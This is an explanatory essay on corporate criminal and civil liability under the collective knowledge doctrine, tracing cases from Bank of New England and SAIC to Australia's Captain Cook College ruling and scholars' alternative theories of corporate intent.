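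She also told the jury that it could find intent if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank as an organisation had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. To decide whether the bank had shown such indifference, jurors were to consider whether it had told its staff about the law, checked that they obeyed it and responded properly to later warnings.

The bank objected that this allowed a jury to convict it merely for having a poor communications network. Bownes answered that "Corporations compartmentalize knowledge" by dividing duties and operations into smaller parts, and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of those parts. He quoted Dalton's passage on the trucking company and concluded that the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" because the bank was organised like other large companies.

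### Who knew what at the bank

The evidence at trial hardly required adding together what different employees knew. The bank had made head tellers and branch managers responsible for the reports. The branch's two head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy, knew about McDonough's withdrawals and the reporting rule, and a bank auditor had discussed the rule with them. Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that she knew the withdrawals were reportable because Murphy had told her, and that Murphy had once decided not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Nyquist and colleagues conclude that the court seems to have relied on Murphy's own state of mind, which would make this an ordinary case of respondeat superior.

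That is probably the best reading, although it doesn't explain everything. The jury acquitted McDonough, and it acquitted Murphy and Orlandella of helping the bank to break the law. An appeals court reviews the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, so Bownes only had to decide whether a jury could have believed Wong. Her story about the good customer also concerned only one of the 31 withdrawals. For the rest, he pointed out that staff had thought McDonough was a bookmaker, suspected him of splitting the cheques to avoid a report, and never asked whether they should file one. He held that a jury could call this flagrant indifference. Still, the evidence of indifference consisted mostly of what particular employees knew and did not do.

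The maximum fine was $500,000 for each felony. The court counted 31 felonies, for a limit of $15.5 million, and described the actual fine as "far below" it. The bank also paid a civil penalty of $31,000, or $1,000 for each missing report (Zagaris, 1988, *Bank of New England Fined for Violations of Bank Secrecy Act*).

Elliott writes that most federal appeals courts have since adopted the doctrine but that courts rarely apply it. Nyquist and colleagues, however, say that acceptance is far from universal, particularly in civil cases.

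### Adding up intent

In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York, Inc.* (1990), a Pennsylvania jury convicted a bank of conspiring to defraud the United States. Judge DuBois accepted that a company has the collective knowledge of its employees, but wrote that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly". Prosecutors needed evidence that at least one of the bank's agents had meant to join the conspiracy.

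Crudo and Schalkwyk (2017), in *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind*, explain why intent might be harder to pool than knowledge. Facts known to several people can add up to enough knowledge, but intent depends on its quality, not its amount, and it is hard to see how several innocent intentions could combine into a guilty one. Courts have not always followed this distinction. In a 1986 fraud case between two energy companies, the judge said he had to find an employee with the specific intent to defraud, but he found the company liable without identifying one, because it had been blind to obvious truths.

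The question arose again when prosecutors charged Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility. One of its gas pipelines exploded in a San Francisco suburb in 2010 and killed eight people, and prosecutors accused it of ignoring the dangers of its older pipelines, as Insurance Journal reported in *Judge Orders PG&E to Face Most Charges in Deadly California Pipeline Blast* (2015). The U.S. Attorney's Office announced the first charges in April 2014, for knowingly and wilfully violating the Pipeline Safety Act. Prosecutors charged no individuals and told the grand jury that the company could act wilfully through the actions of all its employees.

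PG&E asked the court to dismiss the charges. According to Courthouse News, its lawyer Steven Baur argued at a hearing that collective knowledge cannot prove specific intent. Judge Thelton Henderson refused the request in December 2015. He noted that the prosecutor had not asked the grand jury to build intent out of "innocent pieces of information". He reasoned that PG&E had a legal duty to follow the safety rules, and that if its employees' knowledge showed it was failing in that duty, it could be said to have wilfully disregarded it. He relied on the decision about the sick truck driver.

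This ruling decided only whether the case could go ahead. A judge may dismiss charges over a mistake in grand jury proceedings only if the mistake harmed the defendant, so PG&E faced a difficult test. But the jury instruction at the 2016 trial allowed jurors to find that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. One commentator nevertheless called the case the first in decades to hold a company liable on a theory of collective intent. Nyquist and colleagues doubt this, and the trial instruction supports them.

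Prosecutors in the same federal district had also charged the delivery company FedEx with conspiring with online pharmacies to deliver illegal prescriptions. FedEx complained that the grand jury had heard a theory of "collective mens rea". In April 2016 the court declined to dismiss the charges, because FedEx had not shown that the grand jury's instructions endorsed collective intent and had cited no binding authority against those instructions. Crudo and Schalkwyk regard the case as the first use of collective intent for a non-regulatory offence. That seems too strong, because the prosecutors had argued that the instructions concerned only knowledge. The case ended before the judge had to decide on a final instruction about intent.

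According to Nyquist and colleagues, the decisions that inferred wilfulness from pooled knowledge shared a regulatory duty to act, a definition of wilfulness that included indifference, and facts that suggested deliberate disregard rather than an innocent mistake. Without these features, there is little support for finding intent where no employee had it.

Federal prosecutors have also become less interested in adding together what different employees know. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti of the Justice Department said that prosecutors enforcing the law against foreign bribery should focus on individuals' misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories". That December, he and the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal penalty against a company only if they could also charge an individual. This policy does not bind the states, and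 a later administration could reverse it.

### Three operations under one name

Lawyers use "collective knowledge" to describe three things a court may do, and the cases support some more strongly than others. A court may treat the company as knowing every fact that any of its employees knows. It may draw a conclusion from those facts and treat the company as knowing that too, even if no employee drew it. Or it may infer that the company meant to break the law.

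Having facts is different from drawing a conclusion from them. Diamantis (2019), a law professor at the University of Iowa, illustrates this in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* with an example about money. Someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to say whether they have five dollars, but most people do not know the answer until they add the amounts and get $4.94.

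The conclusion in the Sawyer case was obvious, because a driver cannot be off duty at home while an official in Wisconsin is fining him for an overweight truck. Dalton's conclusion about Brown took more judgement, because Brown had himself asked to drive, and someone at the company would have had to work out that the letters, and the drivers' confusion about them, made that request unreliable. Dalton asked whether the company had enough information to know, without treating this inference as a separate step, and said that it could have found the violation by taking a "realistic approach" to its own policy.

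The false certificate described earlier shows what each operation can establish. Employee A signed it without knowing of a conflict of interest that employee B knew about. If a court adds the facts, the company knows both that it gave the certificate and that the conflict exists. Anyone who knew both facts would see at once, without any expertise, that the certificate is false. The Sawyer case supports both operations on similar facts, since one employee had a false document and another had the information that disproved it.

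But prosecutors would also have to prove a guilty purpose, because the false statement must be wilful. A believed what he signed, and B did not know that anything needed correcting. The decisions on intent give little help here. DuBois would have required one employee who meant to deceive, and Henderson's ruling depended on a safety duty that employees knew the company was neglecting. Nyquist and colleagues find no case that has used the doctrine to establish criminal intent on facts like these.

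Suppose instead that the agency had told the company's president a year earlier that staff were signing certificates without checking for conflicts, and that he had done nothing. The case would be more like Sawyer, where the inspector's warning mattered a great deal. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a judge that indifference is enough for a false statement, as it was for truckers' logs. But the prosecutor might not need the doctrine, because the president's own disregard of the warning could be imputed to the company in the usual way.

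The result could also differ if the crime required something less than wilfulness. An appeals court in Massachusetts said in 2011 that judges may pool employees' knowledge where a crime requires only knowledge, but not where it requires intent or recklessness. In 2022 the same court relied on pooled knowledge to find enough evidence to charge a company with labour trafficking. New Hampshire's highest court took a broader view in 1997. It upheld a college fraternity's conviction after underage drinking, holding that the fraternity had acted recklessly because of what its members knew. The difference matters in cases like the school assistant's, where the combined facts show a serious risk but not a certainty.

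## Why have courts refused to build guilt from innocent pieces of knowledge?

Two real cases resemble the false certificate described earlier. In each, a contractor had assured the US government that it had no conflicts of interest, while some of its employees knew about dealings that might have been conflicts. The government, or a whistleblower acting for it, can sue over such assurances under the False Claims Act, which covers only those who act "knowingly". In both cases, federal appeals judges rejected the idea that a jury could add together what different employees knew to find that the company had acted knowingly.

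### A nuclear adviser with other clients

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large engineering and technology company, began advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1992. The commission was considering a national rule on when slightly radioactive material from nuclear sites could be recycled and sold, and it wanted advice from a firm with no stake in the answer.

SAIC therefore promised in the contract not to take work that might create a conflict of interest, to get written approval if it had reason to believe that a proposed job might create one, and to tell the commission immediately if it discovered a conflict later. It also certified that it was not advising any organisation regulated by the commission on the same subject. It repeated this certification each time the two sides amended the contract, and again in a second contract in 1999.

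That October, a member of the public complained at an open meeting that SAIC was working for companies with an interest in recycling. The commission asked SAIC about its other work, learned of contracts with British Nuclear Fuels and Bechtel Jacobs, and ordered it to stop work. Both clients were helping to clean up a government nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. SAIC had estimated radiation doses for Bechtel Jacobs and weighed the costs and benefits of recycling material from the site. The government alleged that an employee had pasted part of a report for the commission into a report for Bechtel Jacobs. An SAIC vice-president, Gerald Motl, had worked on the commission's contract while on the board of a trade association for recyclers of radioactive metal.

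SAIC replied that it had reasonably seen no conflict. The Department of Energy ran the Oak Ridge site, and the commission had no authority over work done there. But the commission would gain authority over the material once it went on sale, and several SAIC employees acknowledged at trial that British Nuclear Fuels intended to sell it. SAIC also had a computer system for finding conflicts. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Rejects "Collective Knowledge" But Shines Spotlight on Processes* (2011) explains that the system omitted some of the company's business relationships and described projects incompletely.

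The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find that SAIC had acted knowingly. Jurors could find that at least one employee, not necessarily the one who signed the certificates, had known of a conflict that contradicted the company's statements, or had been deliberately ignorant or reckless about it. Or they could combine everything that employees had learned on company business into "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a "reasonably complete picture" of the false claims, they could find that SAIC itself had that picture.

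The jury found that SAIC had knowingly made 60 false claims for payment and 17 false statements. It put the government's loss at about $1.97 million, which was everything the commission had paid on those claims. The Act triples such losses, so with penalties SAIC owed about $6.5 million. The jury also awarded the government $78 for breach of contract, a claim that did not depend on what SAIC knew.

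### What "knowingly" covers

SAIC appealed, and in December 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington set aside the False Claims Act verdict, ordered a new trial and left the $78 award in place. Judge Tatel (2010), in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation*, began with the Act's definition of "knowingly". It covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth, and requires no specific intent to defraud.

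Congress added this definition in 1986. A Senate committee wanted to catch "ostrich-like" corporate officers who shield themselves from knowledge of false claims that their subordinates submit. The committee said that the Act should not punish honest mistakes or mere negligence, and that contractors had only a "limited duty to inquire". Tatel concluded that a contractor who makes a false claim by mistake is liable only if it deliberately avoided the truth or acted with "aggravated gross negligence".

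The instruction about a collective pool let the jury go beyond this limit. Tatel explained that the jury could have found against SAIC even if it believed that the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts and that no individual had known, or been reckless in not knowing, about both the commission's contract and the other clients. A company in that position has made a mistake at worst. Tatel also objected that the pool did not distinguish the company's officers from potentially thousands of ordinary employees.

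The government relied on the Bank of New England case, and Tatel gave two reasons for not following it. The first was that the proof of the bank's intent had depended on what specific employees intended. This is not quite right, because the jury could also find intent in the organisation's "flagrant" indifference. The second reason is stronger. The judges in the bank case had allowed pooling so that companies could not escape liability by dividing knowledge among their staff. Congress had already dealt with that problem in the False Claims Act by defining knowledge to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard.

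The government then argued that the instruction made no difference. Tatel agreed that the jury could have reached the same verdict without it, since some employees knew about both SAIC's promises and its other clients. But the government's lawyers had repeatedly invoked collective knowledge in their closing arguments. The jury might have accepted that SAIC's checks were generally adequate and that its staff honestly saw no conflict, and still have found against the company by pooling what its employees knew. The trial judge had warned jurors that negligence was not enough, but Tatel thought the collective knowledge instruction undermined that warning.

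### Why the facts stayed apart

Tatel's opinion leaves room for a company to be liable even when no employee has the whole picture. He wrote that a contractor's structure may be evidence of deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard if it prevented the company from learning facts that made its claims false. A jury could consider SAIC's "systems and structure" as well as its employees' actions.

Under this approach, a jury would look at why the employees never combined what they knew. The National Law Review article, by lawyers at the firm Sheppard Mullin, predicted that plaintiffs would now argue that a better database or a larger meeting would have brought one employee's information to another. The gaps in SAIC's database are evidence of this kind. But a poor database may show only negligence, which is not enough. A plaintiff would have a much stronger case if managers had kept using the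 database after learning that it left out many clients.

Tatel's opinion doesn't settle whether some individual must have been reckless about the company's structure, or whether the structure alone can be evidence that the company was reckless. He wrote of "the company" acting recklessly, which could mean either. If an individual must be at fault, his approach is a form of ordinary imputation. If not, it could apply to a company in which no single manager was reckless.

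### Westinghouse and First Equity

Tatel borrowed his best-known phrase, about "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge", from *Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Company* (2003). The case concerned a contractor at a government nuclear site in South Carolina and an undisclosed conflict of interest. The appeals court said in a footnote that a jury could not find scienter by combining the knowledge of officials who had never been in contact and did not know what the others were doing about the claim. Nyquist and colleagues loosely based their false certificate example on this case.

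The Westinghouse court still held that a company could be liable even if the employee who signed the certificate was unaware of other employees' wrongdoing. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a company could avoid liability by setting up an office that did nothing but sign certificates. The court refused only to construct a guilty state of mind that no employee had.

A federal judge in New York had reasoned differently in *First Equity Corp. v. Standard & Poor's Corp.* (1988), a case against the financial publisher. Nyquist and colleagues quote his view that a company may be charged with its employees' collective knowledge, but that this does not give it a culpable state of mind "possessed by no single employee". Tatel's ruling is stricter because, under the False Claims Act, he would not let pooled facts prove even knowledge.

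### Whose state of mind counts in securities fraud?

Investors who sue a company for fraud under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 must prove scienter, which here means an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, though courts also accept some forms of recklessness. Since 1995, investors have had to set out specific facts at the start of the case that give rise to a "strong inference" of scienter. This standard is difficult to meet when one executive makes a statement and somebody else in the company knows that it is false. Federal appeals courts in different regions have disagreed about how to handle such cases.

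Abril and Olazábal, in *The Locus of Corporate Scienter* (2006), contrast two decisions from 2005. In the first, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, had predicted that the company would sell 800,000 of its new Cube computers in their first year. Investors alleged that engineers and senior managers knew of production problems that threatened the computer. The appeals court for the western states considered only whether Jobs knew, found the allegations about him not specific enough, and upheld the dismissal. In the second, investors alleged that the tyre maker Bridgestone had concealed what it knew about tyres linked to fatal rollover accidents. The appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee let the case continue because of what was allegedly known by an officer who had not made the statements at issue.

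Abril and Olazábal point out that *Nordstrom, Inc. v. Chubb & Son, Inc.* (1995), an insurance dispute, did not reject collective scienter, although the Apple judges relied on it as if it had. The judges in Nordstrom accepted that collective scienter could "theoretically" make a company liable, but it would not have changed the result in that case. They quoted an earlier decision under which investors would need to show either that top managers knew the truth and failed to stop a misleading statement, or that management had recklessly failed to set up a procedure for getting correct information out. The second possibility resembles what Tatel later said about a company's structure.

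Other courts have looked for a guilty person among those responsible for the statement. In *Southland Securities Corp. v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered only what was in the minds of the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or who supplied information for it, and not the knowledge of employees in general. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011), which had represented SAIC, cited a 2008 ruling about Home Depot as another rejection of collective scienter and argued that Tatel's reasoning should help companies in securities cases too. It also objected that a company's current shareholders end up paying for what wayward employees did without management's knowledge.

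*Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008) is more favourable to investors. Judge Richard Posner imagined that General Motors had announced sales of a million SUVs when the true number was zero. Investors could infer that the company meant to deceive them without naming the person responsible, because executives who knew the truth must have approved so dramatic a claim. Later that year, in a case against the lender Dynex Capital, the appeals court in New York agreed that investors can sometimes prove a company's intent without identifying a guilty officer, but held that these investors had not alleged enough.

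In a 2014 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the court that had decided the Bridgestone case adopted a more precise rule from Abril and Olazábal's article. A company has scienter if anyone who made, ordered, prepared, reviewed, approved or supplied information for the false statement had it. The scienter of a senior manager or director also counts if that person ratified, recklessly disregarded or tolerated the statement afterwards. Under this rule, an Apple engineer's knowledge of the Cube's problems would not count toward Apple's scienter if the engineer had no part in the sales forecast.

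In Posner's example, at least one executive at the imaginary car maker must have known the truth, but the investors cannot say which one. The example therefore involves no innocent knowledge, although it is sometimes read as an endorsement of pooling. Similarly, the Bridgestone case concerned a particular officer who allegedly knew. These judges disagree about how close the guilty person must be to the statement and how early investors must identify him. None of them clearly accepts that a company can commit fraud when nobody in it had a guilty mind.

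### The Justice Department's change of policy

The Justice Department's turn against collective knowledge in 2025 began with foreign bribery. In a memorandum of 9 June, the department told prosecutors to focus on cases in which individuals had committed crimes and "not attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". When Matthew R. Galeotti presented the memorandum the next day, he called this focus uncontroversial and said that defence lawyers had often made the same argument (*Head of Justice Department's Criminal Division Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*).

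The memorandum's wording is broader than Galeotti's phrase "collective knowledge theories". A prosecutor who followed the memorandum closely would avoid both adding up what employees knew and blaming a company for the way it kept them apart. But the memorandum covers only criminal cases of foreign bribery. It does not affect False Claims Act lawsuits, which are civil and which whistleblowers can also bring, so Tatel's argument based on a company's structure is still available there.

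Other statements that year applied to corporate crime more widely. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reports that a May memorandum on white-collar crime made prosecuting individuals the "first priority" and said that not all corporate misconduct warrants federal prosecution. In December, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, ruled out criminal settlements with companies unless there was proof of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A jury would need the same proof, but many corporate cases are settled before they reach one, so prosecutors could previously use a doubtful theory in negotiations.

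Miller & Chevalier, a firm that advises on bribery law, expects the department's approach to change if the department consistently follows its statement about collective knowledge. Nyquist and colleagues expect less difference, because the doctrine has seldom decided a criminal case. They still warn companies not to appear to benefit from keeping their own departments apart, since prosecutors might treat the separation as deliberate.

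### Objections to the doctrine

Some of the objections below are more damaging than others, because they apply even to adding facts together and not only to intent. The First Equity judge's objection, that a company has no guilty mind if none of its employees does, concerns only intent. Tatel's court had similarly held, in a 1996 case against Air France, that employees' separate acts of negligence could not be combined into a wrongful corporate intent. Defenders of the doctrine can point out that wilfulness in the truck drivers' cases included plain indifference to the law, and an organisation can perhaps be indifferent even if nobody in it has a bad purpose. This answer works only where a statute defines wilfulness that broadly, and it gives no reason to think that a company can intend to defraud someone if none of its employees does.

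Critics argue that Congress excluded careless people when it required knowledge. If no employee put the facts together, the worst anyone did was carelessly fail to pass them on. A court that treats the combined facts as the company's knowledge therefore convicts it of a serious offence for a minor fault. Diamantis quotes the lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, who wrote in 1997 that the result would be "a criminal conviction for simple negligence".

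Sometimes no one has even been negligent. In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, Elliott imagines a tax preparer whose employee unknowingly sends the government a return containing false information. A colleague knows the information is false but is off sick that day. If the court combines what the two employees know, the firm has knowingly filed a false return, although neither employee did anything wrong.

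The best reply relies on the difference between having facts and drawing a conclusion from them. Diamantis, in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, calls the doctrine "toothless" if it only adds up facts. But a company that knew everything that follows from its employees' facts would be what philosophers call logically omniscient, which no person or company can be. Nobody objects to attributing obvious conclusions, though. *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, also by Diamantis, mentions a woman who has a work call and a dentist's appointment at 1 p.m. and surely knows that they clash. The objection is therefore weak against the false truckers' logs, where the conclusion was equally plain. It is much stronger in SAIC's case, because deciding whether the Oak Ridge work created a conflict meant interpreting regulations that divided authority between two agencies. Diamantis would let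 courts attribute a conclusion to a company according to how much effort it would have taken to reach and whether similar companies reach such conclusions.

The Bank of New England objected on appeal that pooling employees' knowledge punishes a company for poor communication. This objection applies to adding facts together as well as to intent. Large companies divide work among people who never meet, and they cannot tell everyone everything. In a 1992 insurance case, a federal judge wrote that attributing every employee's knowledge to a company "would likely paralyze" it. Diamantis agrees that the doctrine would push companies to spend too much on collecting information. He notes that JPMorgan already had three times more compliance officers than the FBI had agents.

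How serious this problem is depends on the law. Trucking companies had to collect logs and banks had to report large cash withdrawals, so they knew in advance which facts mattered and could arrange for somebody to compare them. Under a general prohibition of fraud, a company could not know which facts to bring together. SAIC was in between, because it had promised to look for conflicts of interest and so knew what to look for but not where. A court could also reduce the burden by counting only the knowledge of managers, or of people who worked on the statement in question, as the Omnicare rule does.

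**Blame without a blameworthy person.** A criminal conviction condemns a company as well as costing it money. Critics argue that a company deserves condemnation only if someone in it does, and that the punishment falls on shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong. But the objection about shareholders would also rule out convicting a company for a crime that a single employee committed against its instructions. The Supreme Court rejected the same complaint in the railway case of 1909.

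The point about blame is more serious, but it assumes that if nobody knew, nobody was to blame. Diamantis tests this with an exploding gas pipeline, a case modelled on PG&E's. Lawyers in the back office know the safety standards, workers in the field know how the company is operating the pipeline, and the two groups never exchange information. The reason may be innocent, such as a technical fault that nobody could have discovered. Executives may have decided that a channel between the two groups was too expensive. Or an executive may have closed an existing channel to protect the company from prosecution.

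Few people would call the company blameless in the last case, so a company can deserve blame even when no employee knew of the violation. The law on wilful blindness probably would not reach it, because the executive kept other people from learning something rather than avoiding the knowledge himself. But the case doesn't justify the collective knowledge doctrine, which would treat all three companies alike. To tell them apart, a court would have to find out why the information was not shared.

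**Less reason to find things out.** If a company knows whatever any employee knows, each new fact an employee learns could help to convict it. Diamantis observes that audits, which companies need to prevent crime, can also produce the knowledge that turns lawful conduct into a crime. A cautious company might therefore audit less. He concludes, however, that the doctrine mainly gives companies more reason to find things out, because a company that already has to answer for facts scattered among its employees can avoid an offence only by collecting those facts and acting on them.

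Both effects are possible, because the doctrine gives a company good reason to pass on what its employees already know, but not to run a test whose result nobody yet knows. An unknown result cannot be added to the company's pooled knowledge. In the school assistant case, a company could avoid liability for pooled knowledge by never asking its model a question about medicines. The rule that requires one knowing employee has the same weakness, so this objection does not favour either rule, but it is a reason for the law to require testing.

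### The advantage of keeping staff apart

The main argument for pooling is that companies would otherwise benefit from ignorance. The less each employee knows, the less likely any one of them knows enough to make the company liable under respondeat superior. Diamantis compares large companies to an assembly line, where no worker needs to know how to build a car, but these companies often have no foreman who understands the whole operation. Managers also learn which facts their superiors would rather not hear.

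There is better evidence that scattered knowledge protects companies than that they scatter it to protect themselves. In a survey from the 1980s, district attorneys in California said that the difficulty of proving an individual's intent discouraged them from charging companies. But scattered knowledge also costs companies money. One estimate put the cost to the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, of failing to share knowledge at $31.5 billion in 2002. Most companies probably have scattered knowledge because they are large, and many would pay to reduce the scattering. A rule that rewards ignorance still gives them less reason to do so.

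Tatel answered that the law can deal with deliberate separation directly. This is convincing for the False Claims Act, where reckless disregard is enough and a plaintiff can use the company's structure to prove it. It is less convincing for a crime that requires actual knowledge, where the only substitute is wilful blindness. The US Supreme Court said in 2011 that a wilfully blind person must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The executive who kept the pipeline company's lawyers away from its field workers might meet neither condition. So the argument for pooling is strongest for statutes that require knowledge and do not accept recklessness.

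### Hagemann and Grinstein's narrower doctrine

In a 1997 article, Hagemann and Grinstein proposed a compromise in which a court could add together what different employees knew only if the company was deliberately avoiding the truth. They called the broad version of the doctrine "a frightening bedtime story", as Elliott reports, and argued that the Bank of New England case and the decisions before it had implicitly required this wilful blindness.

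Many of the facts suggest wilful blindness, such as the bank staff's suspicions about McDonough and the inspector's warning to Sawyer's president. But the judges did not say it was required. In the bank case, the appeals court approved an instruction that jurors add up the employees' knowledge, whether or not anyone had been avoiding the truth.

The case of the sick truck driver also fits Hagemann and Grinstein's reading badly. Nobody at the company seems to have believed that Carlton Brown was probably unfit to drive, or to have taken steps to avoid finding out. Judge Dalton convicted the company because it had ignored signs that its letters were pushing sick men to work. That is indifference after a warning, which is less than wilful blindness. Hagemann and Grinstein's reading is better as a proposal for what the law should be than as an account of what those courts did.

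Elliott objects that the proposal contradicts itself. Wilful blindness means avoiding knowledge, but in these cases the employees already have the knowledge and nobody has put it together. A company would both know the facts and be avoiding them. The contradiction disappears if the blind person is a particular manager and the people with the knowledge are his staff. Elliott accepts that the theory is straightforward when the evidence points to one individual. His objection is persuasive when no manager was avoiding anything and the way the company was organised kept the facts apart.

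The compromise also means that pooling would matter in few cases. If a manager was wilfully blind to the fact that the prosecution must prove, the law already treats him as knowing it, and ordinary imputation makes his knowledge the company's. Pooling would help the prosecution only when a manager suspected that something was wrong but not what it was, because his employees' knowledge could supply the details. It would not help against a company in which nobody suspected anything because it was nobody's job to look.

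## Can a company's systems show what it knew when no employee knew it?

If it was nobody's job to look for a problem, that is usually because of how the company arranged its staff, software and procedures. Several scholars think courts should judge those arrangements directly instead of adding up what employees knew. Some judges on Australia's highest court have begun to do so.

### Effort and obviousness

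Building on his distinction between having facts and drawing a conclusion from them, Diamantis proposes a sliding test in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* to replace the choice between respondeat superior and simple addition. The test has two factors. The first is how much effort the company would have needed to manage the information well enough to reach the conclusion. The second is obviousness, or how well similar companies would have done with the same information.

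Suppose one customer collects the same restricted drug from two branches of a pharmacy chain on the same day. If the chain's database records both collections, a search for such cases takes seconds, and other chains run one every night, then the chain knows about the double collection even if no employee noticed it. If the branches instead keep paper records in different cities and the customer gives different names, the chain has a record of each collection but does not know that the same person made both.

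Diamantis's reasons are partly economic. He cites estimates that white-collar crime costs the United States around half a trillion dollars a year, and notes that companies' spending on compliance already rivals what American cities spend on police. A good rule would therefore make companies process information as far as the benefit to society justifies the cost, which differs between a small firm and a large bank. He also says the test matters for recklessness.

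A court that compares a company with its competitors does much the same as it would in a negligence case. The test differs from negligence only if "obvious" means something that comparable companies routinely work out. It also gives a poor result if a whole industry ignores the same danger, since no competitor would have reached the conclusion either.

### Controls that take in too little

Elliott borrows from management cybernetics, a field founded by the British academic Stafford Beer that studies how large organisations regulate themselves. In Beer's model, one part of an organisation does the work, another keeps the work within the rules, and managers deal only with special cases. The regulating part cannot handle every detail, so its designers decide which information to discard. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* gives the example of a thermostat in a squirrel cage, where the thermostat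 needs only "too hot" and "too cold" rather than the exact temperature.

Elliott would let a jury combine employees' knowledge only when the company's controls discarded information that the law required it to notice. If a statute specifies what a company must report, a court can compare the company's procedures with the statute. For a general crime such as fraud, he suggests considering the industry's best practice, how many similar offences went undetected, and how easily the company could have redesigned its controls. The tax preparer whose colleague was off sick would escape liability if it could show that the lapse went against both its policies and its staff's usual practice.

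Elliott's main example, the Bank of New England, fits his test less well than he thinks. He describes a reporting procedure too crude to detect what the customer was doing. But according to Judge Bownes's opinion, the information reached the right people, who did nothing with it.

Elliott argues that adding up the employees' knowledge shows that a company with poor controls had the information it needed to obey the law. He does not claim that the company had a state of mind like a person's, and he concedes that his theory may be controversial because a statute that punishes people who "know" something punishes a state of mind. He replies that legislators wrote these statutes for human beings, and that the purpose of convicting companies is to make them prevent their own crimes. That is a good argument for a new statute, but a judge applying an existing one may not be free to accept it.

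### The cake recipe

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, thinks that a company has a state of mind and that courts can find it in the company's systems, policies and practices. She calls this theory systems intentionality. A company has no brain, memory or intuition, so it can act consistently only by following such systems. Bant's *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022) argues that they both reveal the company's intentions and embody them, so a court can identify those intentions by working out what the systems are for.

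Bant's example is a cook following a recipe. Anyone who watches can tell that the cook means to bake a cake. The cook must also know roughly which ingredients and steps the recipe needs, because otherwise the cake would be a lucky accident. None of this changes if a food processor does the mixing or a helper beats the eggs, even if the helper maliciously and wrongly believes that beating the eggs will ruin the cake. Similarly, Bant thinks the private thoughts of employees who carry out a company's procedures often have no bearing on what the company intends.

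From this she derives the mental states that legal rules require:

- A company that runs a system intends the conduct that makes up the system.
- If the system is of a kind to produce a particular result, and always or usually does produce it, a court may find that the company intended the result as well.
- The company knows the main features of the system, because it could not run the system without knowing them.
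- It is reckless if it unreasonably carries on despite an obvious risk in the system, or despite repeated harm that it does nothing to correct.

The relevant system is the one the company actually operates. Bant gives the example of a business that publishes environmental commitments but works on the principle of profit at any cost. She would treat the published policy as a misleading statement about the company's real attitude.

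Mistakes are the difficult part of the theory. Suppose the cook sets out to make a cake but makes pancakes. The first few times, the cook may have slipped, or may think that oil is as good as butter. But if the cook keeps making pancakes, and especially if the cook starts selling them, then the cook is using a pancake recipe, even if the recipe card is for a cake.

Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, puts the burden of proving a mistake on the company. She reasons that a system which runs repeatedly is unlikely to work by accident, and that the company is well placed to explain how it failed to understand its own methods. It might prove that a machine broke down or that an employee sabotaged a step. Correcting the fault promptly would help its case, while leaving it in place for months would count against it.

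This is a reasonable way to divide the burden of proof in a civil case. In a criminal trial, prosecutors normally have to prove the guilty state of mind. Courts could accept a milder version, in which a company must produce some evidence of a mistake before prosecutors have to rule one out, but shifting the full burden to the company would probably need a statute.

### Captain Cook College

The High Court of Australia gave Bant's theory its most important support in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which sold online diplomas for $13,000 to $20,000. The Australian government paid the fees directly to the college and recorded them, plus a 20% charge, as the student's debt. A student who withdrew by the "census date", two weeks after a unit of study began, owed nothing. More than 90% of enrolments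 came through recruiting agents, who earned 20% of the fee once a student had passed the census dates. The college and its agents could therefore make money from people who would never study.

Two safeguards limited this. About 48 hours after someone applied, a college employee phoned them, without the agent present, to check that they understood the debt and could manage the course. Staff also monitored new students online and withdrew those they could not reach before the first census date. In the first half of 2015, about half of the students left or were withdrawn in time to avoid a debt.

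Enrolments began to fall in April 2015, and agents complained that the process was "convoluted and difficult". On 7 September the college changed the process so that agents could start the phone call themselves while sitting beside the applicant, and staff stopped withdrawing students who had disappeared.

| | Ten months before the change | Three months after it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
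| Enrolments that passed the first census date | 806 | 6,032 |
| Share of those with no log-in to the course | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Share of those who did not complete the course | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| Fees claimed and kept | $7.4 million | $54.2 million |

The consumer regulator sued under a law that forbids "unconscionable" conduct in trade. The law can apply to a system of conduct even if nobody identifies a particular victim. The college replied that it had never intended its agents to cheat anyone, that it had kept other precautions in place, and that an imperfect or careless system is not unconscionable.

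Justice Michelle Gordon rejected this argument by examining the system's design. Citing Bant, she wrote that companies "'think' and act through systems", and that systems exist to achieve certain ends. The college had removed two controls because they worked. It already knew what happened without them, since an audit of a partner's online campus, which did not withdraw absent students, had found that 85% of those who passed the census date had never opened the course. In August 2015 a manager at the college had urged its chief executive to keep rigorous phone checks and to keep withdrawing students whom staff could not reach. Gordon concluded that the college meant to increase its profits at the expense of students who should never have enrolled.

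She also listed the evidence that can prove a system. It includes a company's scripts, pay and promotion criteria, complaints procedures, audit results and the default settings of its automated programs, and, outside the company, patterns of harm to a particular class of customer.

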